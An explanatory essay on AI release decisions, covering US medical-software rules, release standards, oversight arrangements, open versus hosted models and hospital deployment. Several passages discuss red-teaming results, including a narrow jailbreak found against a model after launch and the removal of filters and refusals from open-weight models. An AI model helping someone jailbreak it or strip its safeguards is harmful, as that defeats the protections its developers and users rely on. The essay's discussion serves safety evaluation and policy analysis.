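In the United States, the rules for releasing medical software depend largely on whether the law treats it as a medical device. Under a 2016 act, software that supports a clinician may be exempt if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It also doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, though other exemptions may apply to that software.

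Since 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for devices that can connect to the internet have also had to show the Food and Drug Administration how they will find and fix security flaws. The agency's guidance recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device. A tool that only drafts clinical notes may fall outside these rules, even though a wrong dose in a draft could hurt a patient as badly as a faulty device.

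### The argument for waiting

The case for holding back a product until it passes its tests assumes that harm from a release is hard to undo, that attackers will try to cause it, and that tests predict what those attackers can achieve. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) gave an early version of this reasoning, warning that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to stop from spreading, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model.

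A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable 5 within about five hours of the government's letter. But the developer can't take back stolen passwords or destroy copies of malicious software that the model has already written. A sudden withdrawal also hurts customers who rely on the model. For example, a clinic that lost its assistant overnight would need another way to do the work.

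Somebody will almost certainly attack a popular product. Even if only one user in a million were a capable attacker, a service with 100 million users would have 100 of them. An attack is less likely on a tool that summarises notes inside one hospital, where few outsiders can add text and most have nothing to gain. But one successful attack there could kill a patient, so the tool still needs testing.

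The premise about tests is the weakest, because an attack may fail only because the attacker wasn't good enough. More than 1,000 hours of attempts found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon reported a narrow one two days after the launch. A model can resist universal jailbreaks and still have narrow weaknesses, so Anthropic could not have known from the earlier tests that the launch would go smoothly. Tests therefore give better grounds for delaying a release than for going ahead with one.

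Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Amazon's jailbreak ordinarily counts as a success, whether or not it helped an attacker do anything new. A test used for a release decision should therefore record what the attacker gained and compare it with what they could have done using tools already on the market.

The conclusion needs two more things. Somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and waiting has to prevent more harm than it causes.

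### What should count as passing?

No known defence stops every attack, so a rule allowing no successful attacks would keep every assistant off the market. Anthropic made this argument against the withdrawal of Fable 5, saying that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is consistent with the results of a contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, in which at least one attack succeeded against every model.

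A workable standard has to account for the damage a successful attack can do. Suppose an airline's agent and a bank's agent each face 10,000 attempted frauds a year, and 1% succeed. If the airline's software limits each refund to $200, the airline can lose at most $20,000. If the bank's agent can transfer up to $50,000 at a time, the bank could lose as much as $5 million. The airline might reasonably release its agent at this success rate, but the bank should not. The bank could improve the model, but it should probably lower the transfer limit first.

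Some developers instead compare a new model with what is already available. This is sensible for a single release but works badly as a permanent rule. If each release is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, then after 20 releases the danger can be nearly seven times what it was at the start (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7) without any release breaking the rule. A fixed limit on serious harm avoids this, but someone then has to estimate the harm.

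Delaying release also does harm, so anyone who weighs only the harm from release will wait too often. A delayed medical assistant can't help the patients who would have used it, and security teams go without a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug-design work about tenfold. That is a developer's claim about its own product, and a faster step in the laboratory doesn't bring a drug to patients ten times sooner.

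### Who should decide?

A developer that tests its own model can lose a lot of money if the model fails. Jackson praises OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that no private company should make that decision, since rivals can profit from a delay and may be less careful. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will sometimes act against its immediate commercial interest, but not how often developers release models they should have held back, because those cases are much less likely to become public.

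Outside testers reduce this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors can see far more than an ordinary outsider, but under the *Preparedness Framework* OpenAI's leadership can still reject its own safety group's advice.

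Governments have motives of their own, and the Fable 5 order came with very little explanation. Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is set by law, transparent and based on technical facts. In June, an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. Without published criteria, developers can't know in advance which result would stop a release, and the public can't tell whether the government treats competitors alike.

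The best arrangement is probably for an independent body to test the product against limits set before anyone has seen the results. The developer would still do most of the testing because it has the best access, but it could not change the limits after a bad result, and a government could not invent new ones after the launch.

### Open weights, hosted chatbots and hospital tools

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Samaa TV reports that when OpenAI delayed such a model for more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A hosted chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can add a classifier, suspend an account or withdraw the model.

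Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit a week and will be in use for 100 weeks. With its present safeguards, it also causes 4 units of harm a week. The developer could cut this to 1 by working on the safeguards for another 10 weeks.

| Decision | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 × (10 − 4) + 90 × (10 − 1) = 870 | 100 × (10 − 4) = 600 |
| Wait 10 weeks | 90 × (10 − 1) = 810 | 90 × (10 − 1) = 810 |

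The developer of the hosted chatbot does better by releasing it now, because it can install the improved safeguards in week 11. With open weights, the developer does better by waiting, because people can keep using the first version indefinitely. Waiting is also better for the hosted chatbot if the expected harm in the first 10 weeks exceeds the benefit. Even a small chance of a very destructive cyberattack could make the expected harm that large, which is why developers hold back some hosted models as well.

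In the example, the improved safeguards keep working, which understates the risk of open weights. Someone who downloads a model can run it without its filters and train away its refusals, so testers should attack it with both removed. The example also omits some advantages of open weights. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and independent researchers can examine it closely.

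A hospital makes its own release decision when it switches on a tool, and the developer's tests cover only some of the risks it needs to consider. The safeguards at issue in the Fable 5 case covered hacking, but a model that refuses every request for a cyberattack can still copy a false dose from a referral letter. On the other hand, the hospital knows who its users are, can limit what the tool is allowed to change, and can start with one department.

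The hospital can also measure directly what it loses by waiting, by adding a comparison group to the earlier test that put false statements in simulated referrals. One group of clinicians would correct and sign the tool's drafts, and another would write notes from the same referrals without the tool. If the first group signs more false statements than the second, the hospital should keep the tool switched off, however well the model did in its developer's tests.
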